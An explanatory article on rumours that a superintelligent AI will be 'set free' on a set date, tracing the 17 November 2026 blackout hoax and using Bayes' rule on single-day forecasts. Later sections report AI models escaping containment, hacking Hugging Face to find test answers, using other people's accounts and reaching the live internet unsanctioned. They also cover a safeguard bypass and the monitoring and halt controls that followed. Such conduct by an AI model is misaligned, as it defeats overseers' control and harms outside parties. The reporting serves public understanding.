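# Will an advanced AI be "set free" on a given date? Exact-date predictions of superintelligence, and how its timing is forecast

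## What would it mean for an AI to be "set free" on a particular day?

People occasionally claim that a superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) will soon be "set free" on a specific day, meaning that a company will release it or that it will escape on its own. One such rumour gave the date as 17 November 2026. No known evidence supports any exact date.

Some of the people building very powerful AI think it could arrive soon. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. A person can take that warning seriously without believing a date in a forwarded message. Much of the trouble with such dates is that "set free" can describe at least five quite different events, only some of which can be given an exact date.

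### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Giella calls it hypothetical, and there is no agreed test for its arrival. An exact date would be hard to establish because two engineers could examine the same model on the same day and disagree about whether it qualifies.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence: AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions of AGI also vary, and forecast dates vary with them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff would last, but it would have no single date, just as the Industrial Revolution has none.

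A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model. Release means making a model available to selected users or the public, or publishing its weights. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step.

### Five things "set free" can mean

| Meaning | Can it have a calendar date? | Who would know? | Can people undo it? |
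|---|---|---|---|
| A public product launch | Yes, the company picks it | Staff, partners and some officials, often in advance | Yes, by switching off access |
| Publication of the weights | Yes | The developer, or whoever leaks them | No |
| A gradual widening of what AI may do unsupervised | Only many small dates | Each user knows their own settings | Mostly, at a rising cost |
| An escape from containment | Only after the event | The developer's staff, if they notice | Sometimes |
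| Independence from its makers | A legal change, yes; a practical one, no | Everyone, for a law; perhaps nobody at the time, for the rest | A law, yes; the rest, perhaps not |

### A launch day is ordinary

When a company "releases" an AI, it is usually launching a product. The clearest recent examples come from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. At the start of April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, a step that InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes as unusual.

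The reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to organisations that could use it to repair their systems. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

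On 9 June Anthropic launched a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the launch came less than three months after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public version.

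Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the launch was then reversed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. It then trained an improved classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nineteen days unavailable.

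Anthropic also found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had an obvious interest in finding this, but it named the models it tested. The cause of the shutdown matters less for the question of dates than the fact that a company launched one of the most capable models in the world on a Tuesday and switched it off for everyone on the Friday. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

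A launch day changes who may send the model requests, but it doesn't make the model independent of the company selling it. The model still runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners operate. Classifiers screen incoming requests, and when they block a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 handles it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted version still goes only to vetted organisations. By default, customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

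Launches are also frequent. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, one company alone launches a model about every two weeks. Almost any date that somebody predicts will therefore fall close to a real launch, so a launch near that date doesn't show that the prediction was right.

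An outsider could quite possibly know a launch date early. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Anthropic has separately promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Many people outside the company can therefore know that a model is coming, and a leaked date may turn out to be right, though it would be the date of a product launch.

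### Published weights

Publishing the weights is a much bigger step than opening a service, because it can't be undone. The suspension of Fable 5 worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran it. If the weights had been on the open internet, the same government order would not have stopped any downloaded copies. Safeguards that run as separate systems, such as Anthropic's classifiers, don't protect a downloaded copy either, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

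A developer can schedule a model's publication to the minute and announce it in advance. A thief or a careless employee could also release it without notice. The published model is a large file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware. Publication frees the model from its developer's control but puts it under the control of many other people, some of whom may use it badly. This is a serious concern, but it is different from a machine acting on its own.

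### More and more work without supervision

Of the five meanings, the widening of autonomy is the one most clearly under way, but it has no single date. Suppose an office uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. The office lets it read files in March, change them in May, and send routine emails without asking by autumn. Each change has a date in that office's records, but across AI as a whole, different people grant countless small permissions at different times.

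People have more reason to let newer models work unchecked. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. These scores measure what a model can finish, and people still decide how much to let it do unchecked.

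An office can quickly withdraw a permission it has given an AI, but this is harder once it has let go of the staff who used to do the work. In this way, a reversible change can slowly become hard to reverse without anyone having picked the date.

### Escape, and independence

Containment means the technical limits that keep a model under test away from outside systems. These limits can fail, and there were containment incidents in July and September 2026. An escape happens at a definite moment, and computer logs may later let investigators time it precisely. But a developer who knew beforehand that a model would escape on a particular day would close the gap before then.

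Whether staff can undo an escape depends on whether a copy of the model's weights left the developer's machines. If the model reached an outside network but its weights stayed where they were, staff can cut the connection or shut the model down. If a copy did leave, the result is similar to publishing the weights, except that nobody chose to release them and perhaps nobody knows where the copy is.

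Independence could be legal or practical. Legal independence would require a statute or court ruling that let an AI system do things like own property or sign contracts in its own name. A statute takes effect on a date that anyone can look up, and a later legislature can repeal it.

Practical independence would mean that the makers could no longer stop or correct the system, or that people relied on it so heavily that nobody dared to. Wang seems to have had this in mind when, in remarks that Giella quotes, he urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. This is one executive's judgement, and nobody can test it yet, but if he is right, this form of being "set free" might be permanent. It would also be the hardest form to date, because people might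 recognise it only some time afterwards and disagree about when it began.

A frightening claim with a date attached can come from confusing these meanings. A launch has a date but poses little threat, and nobody could know the date of the more threatening event, a permanent loss of control. Someone who hears "they're releasing it on the 18th" and pictures an escape has confused the two, even if the date is accurate.

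### "Super Intelligence" as a government label

A change in the US government's terminology could also cause confusion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, reports, websites and press statements.

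Trump's idea of renaming AI went from a speech at the United Nations to policy in about a week, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the speech, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social media account, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

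The technology is the same as before. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, so a program that suggests films would count. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the immediate change as linguistic and points out that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to Congress.

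So the term now has two very different meanings. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" and means something beyond the best human minds, while the administration writes "Super Intelligence" and means AI in general. The two sound the same in speech. Even in print, they are easy to confuse. The front page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, says the country is in a race for Super Intelligence, and a reader who doesn't know about the order could easily take that in the industry's older sense.

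Usage is inconsistent even within the country. Giella found federal web pages that mix the two terms, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or come close. There is no evidence so far that the new name has led to any rumour about a date.

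But it now appears alongside some real deadlines. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contained no dates. The deadlines came in December, after the companies met a task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

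By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither of the companies' deadlines is for the arrival or release of any AI system.

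## Where have the exact dates come from?

The best-documented recent date is 17 November 2026, because fact-checkers in several countries investigated the rumour while it was still spreading. Most of the people who shared it were warning of a global blackout, and AI played a smaller part. One early version said a "super-powerful AI" would repair the damage, and a later one listed an "AI takeover" among the possible disasters. The rumour closely resembles the claim that an AI will be "set free", and the sources of nearly all its parts are known.

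### A one-minute test on radio and television

*Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked* (Platt, 2026) traces the rumour's date to a US government notice. On 16 September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, announced a nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System, which lets officials interrupt programmes with urgent warnings. At about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November, the FCC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would interrupt television and radio for roughly a minute with a message that it was only a test.

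James (2026) explains in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test* that mobile phones would not receive the message, although they had in the previous national test in 2023. The agencies also named a backup date, 3 December, in case of a real emergency or severe weather on the 17th. Federal rules require a test at least once every three years, so one was about due.

None of this was secret, but few people know the tests run on a three-year cycle. To anyone who doesn't, an emergency message planned for an exact minute can look like a sign that officials expect an emergency.

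### Ninety days, or seventy-two hours

Some people who shared the rumour said the blackout would last 90 days, and others said 72 hours. The two figures have separate histories.

The 90 days seem to come from a plan for military bases. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a programme called FORTRESS, meant to help major US bases cope alone in an emergency. On 25 October, Fox News reported that the Pentagon was considering requiring bases to keep essential operations going for at least 90 days without outside support, according to Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post on Truth Social Urging People to 'Stock Up'* (2026). Platt found that the Pentagon's public memo does not include the 90-day figure or any date for a civilian outage. People turned a target for how long a base should be able to hold out into a forecast of how long the power would be off.

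The 72 hours come from advice to households. Britain launched its Be Ready campaign on 22 October, encouraging people to keep enough food and water for three days, and the European Commission has given similar advice. People again mistook the length of time to prepare for as the length of a coming disaster. Perfil's *Advierten un apagón mundial el 17 de noviembre* (2026), an Argentine report, describes the resulting claim that 33 countries would lose electricity, internet and banking for 72 hours. Colos (2026), in *Es falso que habrá un apagón mundial el 17 de noviembre*, had debunked it for Peruvian readers by 13 November.

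### The post with the "super-powerful AI"

*Hackers will wipe the banks and switch off the internet* (2026), published by the small technology site KRAKOBIT, gives the most detailed account of the early posts. It identifies the first author as a Brazilian X user who goes by Wesley and wrote in Portuguese. Wesley predicted that hackers would break into the biggest banks, set everyone's account to zero and shut down the internet worldwide for three months while a "super-powerful AI" fixed the vulnerabilities. "COVID 2.0", which Wesley never explained, would follow. The source was an unnamed person on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software, and Wesley admitted that the information was unconfirmed.

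The AI in this story makes repairs rather than breaking loose. Its role resembles the real work that Anthropic's partners were doing with its Mythos models. Wesley may or may not have intended the resemblance.

On the evening of 2 November, Russian-language channels on the messaging app Telegram picked up the story, and it then spread to Threads. As it spread, people added advice to stock up on food, water, cash, gold and silver. By 5 November it had reached Kazakhstan's emergency ministry, which announced that it had issued no warning about cyberattacks or an internet shutdown, and that the 72-hour supply advice going around was routine. It added that phone networks and the 112 emergency number would work even if the internet failed.

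Nobody has shown whether Wesley's post came first. The US fact-checking site Snopes investigated the rumour in an article of 16 November. According to the summary in Lenta.ru's *Стало известно происхождение слухов о глобальном отключении интернета 17 ноября* (2026), Snopes found that the theory began on 16 September, when the test was announced. KRAKOBIT starts from Wesley's post but gives no date for it. The two accounts may be describing different things, since the rumours of a blackout and of an attack on the banks could have started separately and merged later.

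The idea of a scheduled global blackout was older than either. *It is false that a 9-day global blackout will occur*, from the Brazilian fact-checking site Boatos.org, covers messages in several languages claiming that a nine-day blackout would begin in July 2026 as part of a secret plan tied to the United Nations' Agenda 2030. Anyone who wanted to write about 17 November could therefore attach an existing story to that date.

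### The date in the cartoon

Many people first heard the rumour through *The Simpsons*. Springfield loses its electricity in "It's a Blunderful Life", an episode from November 2023, and fans presented this as a prediction.

Reports conflict on whether the episode contains the date. KRAKOBIT found that the episode names no date, and that the viral "prediction" video spliced together two episodes in which nobody says "17 November". But *‘The Simpsons’ predicted a rumored global blackout* (Wigle, 2026) describes a scene in which an older Lisa Simpson writes in her diary about a great blackout on 17 November. The Israeli report *ה-17 בנובמבר מתקרב* (Maariv) attributes the clip's popularity to a date that appears in it. According to Lenta.ru's summary, Snopes also says the episode gives the date as 17 November, without a year.

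Lenta.ru's article isn't fully reliable, since its timestamp is about an hour before the test began, yet it reports that the test had already gone off safely. But the episode very probably does name 17 November, because Wigle's account of the diary supports Lenta.ru on this point and the details are specific. KRAKOBIT may have missed the date because a diary entry can appear on screen without anyone reading it aloud.

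The day matched, but the rest of the scene doesn't fit 2026 well. In the episode, the power returns after six days, on Thanksgiving, the fourth Thursday of November. Six days after 17 November is 23 November, which was Thanksgiving in 2023, the year the episode aired. In 2026 Thanksgiving fell on 26 November, so the blackout would have had to start on 20 November, as Snopes worked out.

The match is also less remarkable than it looks. People searched for it after the FCC had announced its date, and they could search hundreds of episodes of *The Simpsons* and every other series and film. With that much material, somebody could find a scene to go with almost any day of the year.

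### People with something to sell

By mid-November some of the loudest warnings came with a sales pitch for cryptocurrency, digital money such as Bitcoin that people can hold without a bank. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, quotes an anonymous X account called Whale News Daily, which told its followers that their bank accounts would soon be at "$0.00 with no explanation" and that they should move their money into crypto, on a device kept offline, as soon as possible. KRAKOBIT came across two other versions that contradicted each other, one in which Bitcoin would become worthless and another in which only Bitcoin would survive.

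Other sellers used fake videos of the president. Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, examined a TikTok video from 14 November in which Donald Trump seemed to announce a 90-day blackout from the White House briefing room. Someone had doctored footage of a news conference on 9 November, where Trump had said no such thing, and the account that posted it was promoting cryptocurrency. Platt describes a similar video on Facebook and Instagram. Snopes matched that one to remarks Trump had made on 2 November about Democratic candidates, with his voice and mouth movements altered. In the TikTok clip, the fake Trump only promises a blackout "before the end of the year", so viewers must have got the date of 17 November from another source.

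A fake Trump post appeared on X the same day. It urged Americans to withdraw their cash and store 90 days of food, and it thanked a woman who had supposedly been warning of this for months. Lead Stories found no trace of the post on Trump's account or in a separate archive of his posts.

AI came up again on Facebook, this time as a possible cause of disaster. Wilkins quotes a short video with more than 57,000 likes whose maker predicted an attack on technology but couldn't choose between an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can damage electronics), a shutdown of the power grid and "an AI takeover". Although the disaster was undecided, the speaker was much more certain about the date, reporting that people were saying someone had "purposefully scheduled" the event for 17 November.

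### Real outages as proof

Real failures then followed, which Watford (2026) describes in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*. Microsoft had a major outage from 12 to 14 November. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Several large banks had trouble on Monday the 16th, and on the 17th itself, Apple's services and the National Security Agency's internal network had failures. Also on the 16th, CNN reported US intelligence about a possible Iranian plot to use a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Washington, which probably added to the alarm.

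This looked like confirmation to people who had already read the warnings. One Spanish-language TikTok user cited the Microsoft and aviation failures as evidence that the blackout had already begun, according to Newsroom America's *PolitiFact debunks Nov. 17 blackout claims, reports rise in infant bleeding* (2026).

Believers can fairly point out that the warnings were circulating by 2 November, before these failures, and that a cluster like this is unusual. The bank trouble was also fairly close to the prediction, since customers of Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo reported that they couldn't get into their accounts or check their balances.

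But people had specifically predicted that hackers would empty the accounts and bring down the whole internet for months, starting on the 17th. The actual failures began days earlier, ended within hours or days, and had separate technical causes. The FAA traced the flight stoppage to a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas and let flights resume the same day. Federal officials found no evidence that the disruptions were connected. Snopes also questioned why saboteurs would give the US government and the European Union advance notice of their attack.

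The internet is also hard to switch off all at once. KRAKOBIT notes that it consists of many independent networks with no common switch, and that banks keep backup copies of their records. Governments do impose long shutdowns, but within their own borders. Iran cut its population off from the international internet for about four months in 2026.

On Monday the 16th, FEMA wrote on Facebook, "We love a good fan theory as much as anyone," and denied that there was any secret emergency. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that Americans did not need to stockpile. The test interrupted radio and television across the country on Tuesday afternoon as planned, and no global shutdown followed.

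### The date moves

On 8 November, nine days before the test, KRAKOBIT promised readers a follow-up on the 18th about where the rumour's next date would come from.

Two new dates soon appeared. Another "Simpsons" video gave 30 November, and other posts carried a countdown of "15 days". Counted from 18 November, the day after the test, that seems to point to 3 December, the backup date that the FCC and FEMA had announced in September. The agencies no longer needed it because the test had gone ahead, but it was still in the official notice, where anyone looking for a new date with a government connection could find it. Both dates have now passed without a global blackout.

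### OpenAI in January 2025

An earlier rumour was about AI. On 19 January 2025 Axios reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had arranged a closed-door briefing for US government officials in Washington on 30 January. Axios also expected a leading AI company, possibly OpenAI, to announce a breakthrough within weeks in agents that could do complex work at the level of someone with a doctorate. It added that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends that recent progress both excited and frightened them.

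People on social media turned this into a story that OpenAI was close to building superintelligence, or had already built it and was about to tell the government. Altman had given them some encouragement earlier that month, when he joked on X about being near the "singularity", the point at which technological progress runs beyond human control. He had also written in an essay that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond that, at superintelligence.

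The day after the Axios report, Altman wrote that the hype was out of control. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, on 23 January. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, one day after the date of the briefing, and a tool for writing researched reports on 2 February. Axios was right that more capable agents were coming, but none of these products was a superintelligence.

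This rumour was better founded than the one about 17 November, because the reported briefing was directly about AI and the unnamed insiders worked at OpenAI. Altman's denial alone doesn't settle the matter, since he had a commercial interest in what people believed about the company. But in nearly two years, nothing has emerged to suggest that OpenAI had a superintelligence in January 2025. People took real evidence of fast progress and drew a conclusion and a date from it that it didn't support.

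### A chatbot's date, and seven seconds without gravity

At least one date came from a chatbot, which named 27 April 2027 as the day of a blackout. Chatbots readily produce a date when asked, and doing so requires no knowledge of power grids or anyone's plans. The date is the day before the second anniversary of the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which might explain the choice, but that is only a guess. The date is still ahead, so people may well start sharing it again in the spring.

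Some exact-date hoaxes don't need AI. Around the start of 2026, social media users claimed that the Earth would lose its gravity for seven seconds on 12 August. They cited a supposedly leaked NASA document called "Project Anchor", which included a budget of $89 billion. NASA replied that the Earth would have to lose mass to lose gravity. A total solar eclipse, which astronomers had predicted long before, was due that day.

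### How people put a date together

Project Anchor's date came from the eclipse, just as 17 November came from the alert test. Both were real events, publicly scheduled in advance. An earlier case from the United States is almost identical. *Fake Rumors Predicted Nationwide Power Outage* (Johnston, 2017), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a Facebook video that presented a Pentagon communications drill as an electromagnetic attack on the national grid. Using the date of a real event makes a rumour harder to dismiss. Someone who looks up 17 November to check the story will find a government notice about emergencies, and may end up more worried.

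These claims get their authority from people nobody can question, such as Wesley's contact on the dark web and Project Anchor's anonymous leaker. The doctored Trump videos used a famous person instead, and they were easier to disprove because fact-checkers could find the original footage.

After that, almost anything can count as confirmation. KRAKOBIT noticed that, along with the outages and the cartoon, people also pointed to the release of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November, two days after the supposed shutdown. Nobody had said in advance which events would count for or against the prediction, so people could treat a router failure in Arkansas as evidence for it without treating a week of normal service as evidence against it.

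The predicted disaster changes as the rumour is retold. Within a few weeks, the event predicted for 17 November changed from a bank robbery to a power cut and then to a possible AI takeover. An alarming message about an AI being "set free" can therefore be an older rumour with a new disaster, and searching for the date alone may turn up the earlier versions.

After a predicted date passes, people keep the story and change the date. Truth or Fiction, a US fact-checking site, has tracked a hoax about "15 days of darkness" through similarly worded versions in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2023. The 2016 version gives the start date as "Sunday, November 15, 2016", which was a Tuesday. November 15 fell on a Sunday in 2015, so somebody probably changed the year but not the weekday.

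## Could anyone know the day in advance, and what would make a date credible?

An inside source at an AI company can leak a date only if somebody has already chosen it. Companies do choose launch dates, and outsiders sometimes learn of them early, so a rumour that claims an inside source isn't absurd. But companies don't choose the day an AI will escape, and even launch dates often change.

### Launch days move

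OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the development of a model into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model inside isolated computer systems. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work. External deployment is the launch, the only stage that people outside the company notice.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safety checks OpenAI makes before it releases a model. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Before employees get the model, the company tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Employees then use it with access to the internet, the company's source code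 and its internal chat, which OpenAI considers a large step up in risk. Before a public launch, the company runs more tests, including automated attacks and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

Nobody knows how a test will turn out until it has run, so a planned launch day is partly a guess about test results. For example, people expected OpenAI to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but on 28 September the company announced that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar", as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

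If an employee had leaked the October plan in August, they could have been honest and still wrong. Outsiders disagreed about what had happened to the launch. NPR described a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model.

Unpublished schedules also change. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

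### Some changes have no day to leak

An AI system usually gains autonomy in steps, and some of those steps are later reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model it had trained for long tasks, then paused access because the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. After building new tests and improving the monitoring, OpenAI restored limited access. Someone could say the model was "set free" inside OpenAI on the first day of access, on the day access resumed, or never, because access stayed limited.

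Even the developer finds it hard to date the arrival of a new ability. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the top level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI needed two more weeks of evidence and testing to decide that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that level as being able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

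That was a single ability with a written definition, and the company had the model to test. Superintelligence has no agreed test, so a developer would be even less able to name the day a year in advance.

### Models did get out in 2026

AI models got past their developer's limits at least twice in 2026, so stories about AI breaking loose have some basis in fact.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The models got past the controls isolating them and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

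OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and later described it as a "warning shot". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement in which Sam Altman admitted to "a significant security incident". One of the models was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. OpenAI afterwards shut it down, encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

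The people best placed to know about the escape reconstructed it afterwards. An internal OpenAI service became unstable on 4 July, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed it in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A week later it was still finding smaller cases in which models had used other people's accounts.

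The September incident was much smaller. On the 20th, a research model was practising web searches in training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the training run and, from 20 September to 1 October, paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated and closed the gap. It has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

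OpenAI's own explanation suggests that even insiders didn't know the day in advance, and so had no date to leak. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a report in which the company acknowledged that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. If someone had asked the responsible engineers on 19 September whether a model would get online the next day, they would presumably have said no.

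Both incidents show that containment can fail at a leading company, and another failure could happen on any day, including one named in a rumour. But there is no sign that anyone predicted 4 July or 20 September. Neither incident involved a superintelligence, and people regained control of the models both times.

### Who might know more than the engineers?

A thief or disgruntled employee who planned to let a model out by copying its weights on a certain night would know the date in advance. But they would have strong reason to keep quiet, since a public warning would alert the security team. Anyone who learned of the plan and wanted to stop it would do better to tell the company or the police than to post the date anonymously.

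An AI might also plan its own escape, but the date would become known only if someone discovered the plan. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI monitors the full record of what the model Astra does, including its written reasoning. Monitoring can miss things, but staff who read a plan with a date in it could shut the model down before that date.

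A secret date, if there is one, would most likely be for an event inside an AI company. Employees might know which day the company will let staff use a powerful model outside its isolated research systems, months before the public hears of it. They might also know when the company plans to start a project in which AI systems improve their successors without human direction. Lehane wrote in September that such fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. However, Lehane speaks for a company that wants the public's trust, and the situation could change.

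A leaked date of this kind would deserve attention, but it would only mark the start of an attempt whose result nobody yet knew. A company's experiment in self-improving AI, for example, might stall, succeed months later or never get past the safety review.

### How likely is any single day?

A person can think superintelligence is quite likely to come soon and still give almost no chance to any particular day, because that likelihood is spread over many possible days.

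On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed the chance that AI will speed up its own improvement in an "intelligence explosion" and become more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%.

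There are 766 days from 27 November 2026 to the end of 2028. If Erdil's 20% is spread evenly over them, each day has a probability of about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,800. In the conversation itself, Erdil was a little more cautious and gave 10–20% over three years, or between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 5,500 for an average day.

Other forecasters expect it much sooner. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He was speaking as a private citizen. Spread over a year, even that estimate gives an average of only about a 1 in 1,100 chance that it arrives on any given day.

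| Starting belief | Chance for an average day | How strong must evidence be to make one day 90% likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil: about 20% before 2029 | 1 in 3,800 | 34,000 times likelier if the date is right |
| Kokotajlo: over 50% before 2029 (counted here as 50%) | 1 in 1,500 | 14,000 times |
| Christiano: 1 in 3 within a year | 1 in 1,100 | 9,800 times |
| Complete certainty that it comes before 2029 | 1 in 766 | 6,900 times |

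The last row is for a hypothetical person who is certain the event will happen before 2029. Even that person should give an average day a probability of little more than 0.1%, because someone can be sure that an event will happen soon and still have little idea which day it will happen.

The even spread is a simplification. Some days must be more likely than others, perhaps those soon after a company finishes a large training run, and a forecaster might put more of the probability near the end of the period. But even if someone had good reason to think one day was ten times more likely than average, that day would have only about a 1 in 380 chance on Erdil's figure.

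The calculation also makes the rumours look more plausible than they are, in two ways. It treats an intelligence explosion as having a single date, and it covers only the creation of very capable AI. The AI getting free of its makers would be a further event, which might come later or never.

### How much evidence would a date need?

The figures in the table's last column come from Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief with new evidence. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. To get the new odds, you multiply the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

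On Erdil's figure, the odds for an average day are about 1 to 3,800. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To be 90% confident in a named day, a person therefore needs evidence that is about 34,000 times (3,800 × 9) more likely to turn up if the date is right than if it is wrong.

An anonymous post is far too weak as evidence to make a date credible, because such posts often name wrong dates. The rumours about blackouts and lost gravity alone named four days in 2026: 12 August, 17 November, 30 November and 3 December. Each passed without the predicted disaster. Four days in a year is about one in 90, so an ordinary day has at least roughly a 1 in 90 chance of being named.

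Even on the very generous assumption that someone would be certain to post a correct date anonymously, such a post would be at most 90 times more likely for a right date than for a wrong one. That would raise Erdil's figure for an average day from 0.026% to about 2.3%. If only one real secret in twenty leaked this way, which is a more realistic but still invented assumption, the figure would be about 0.12%, or 1 in 850.

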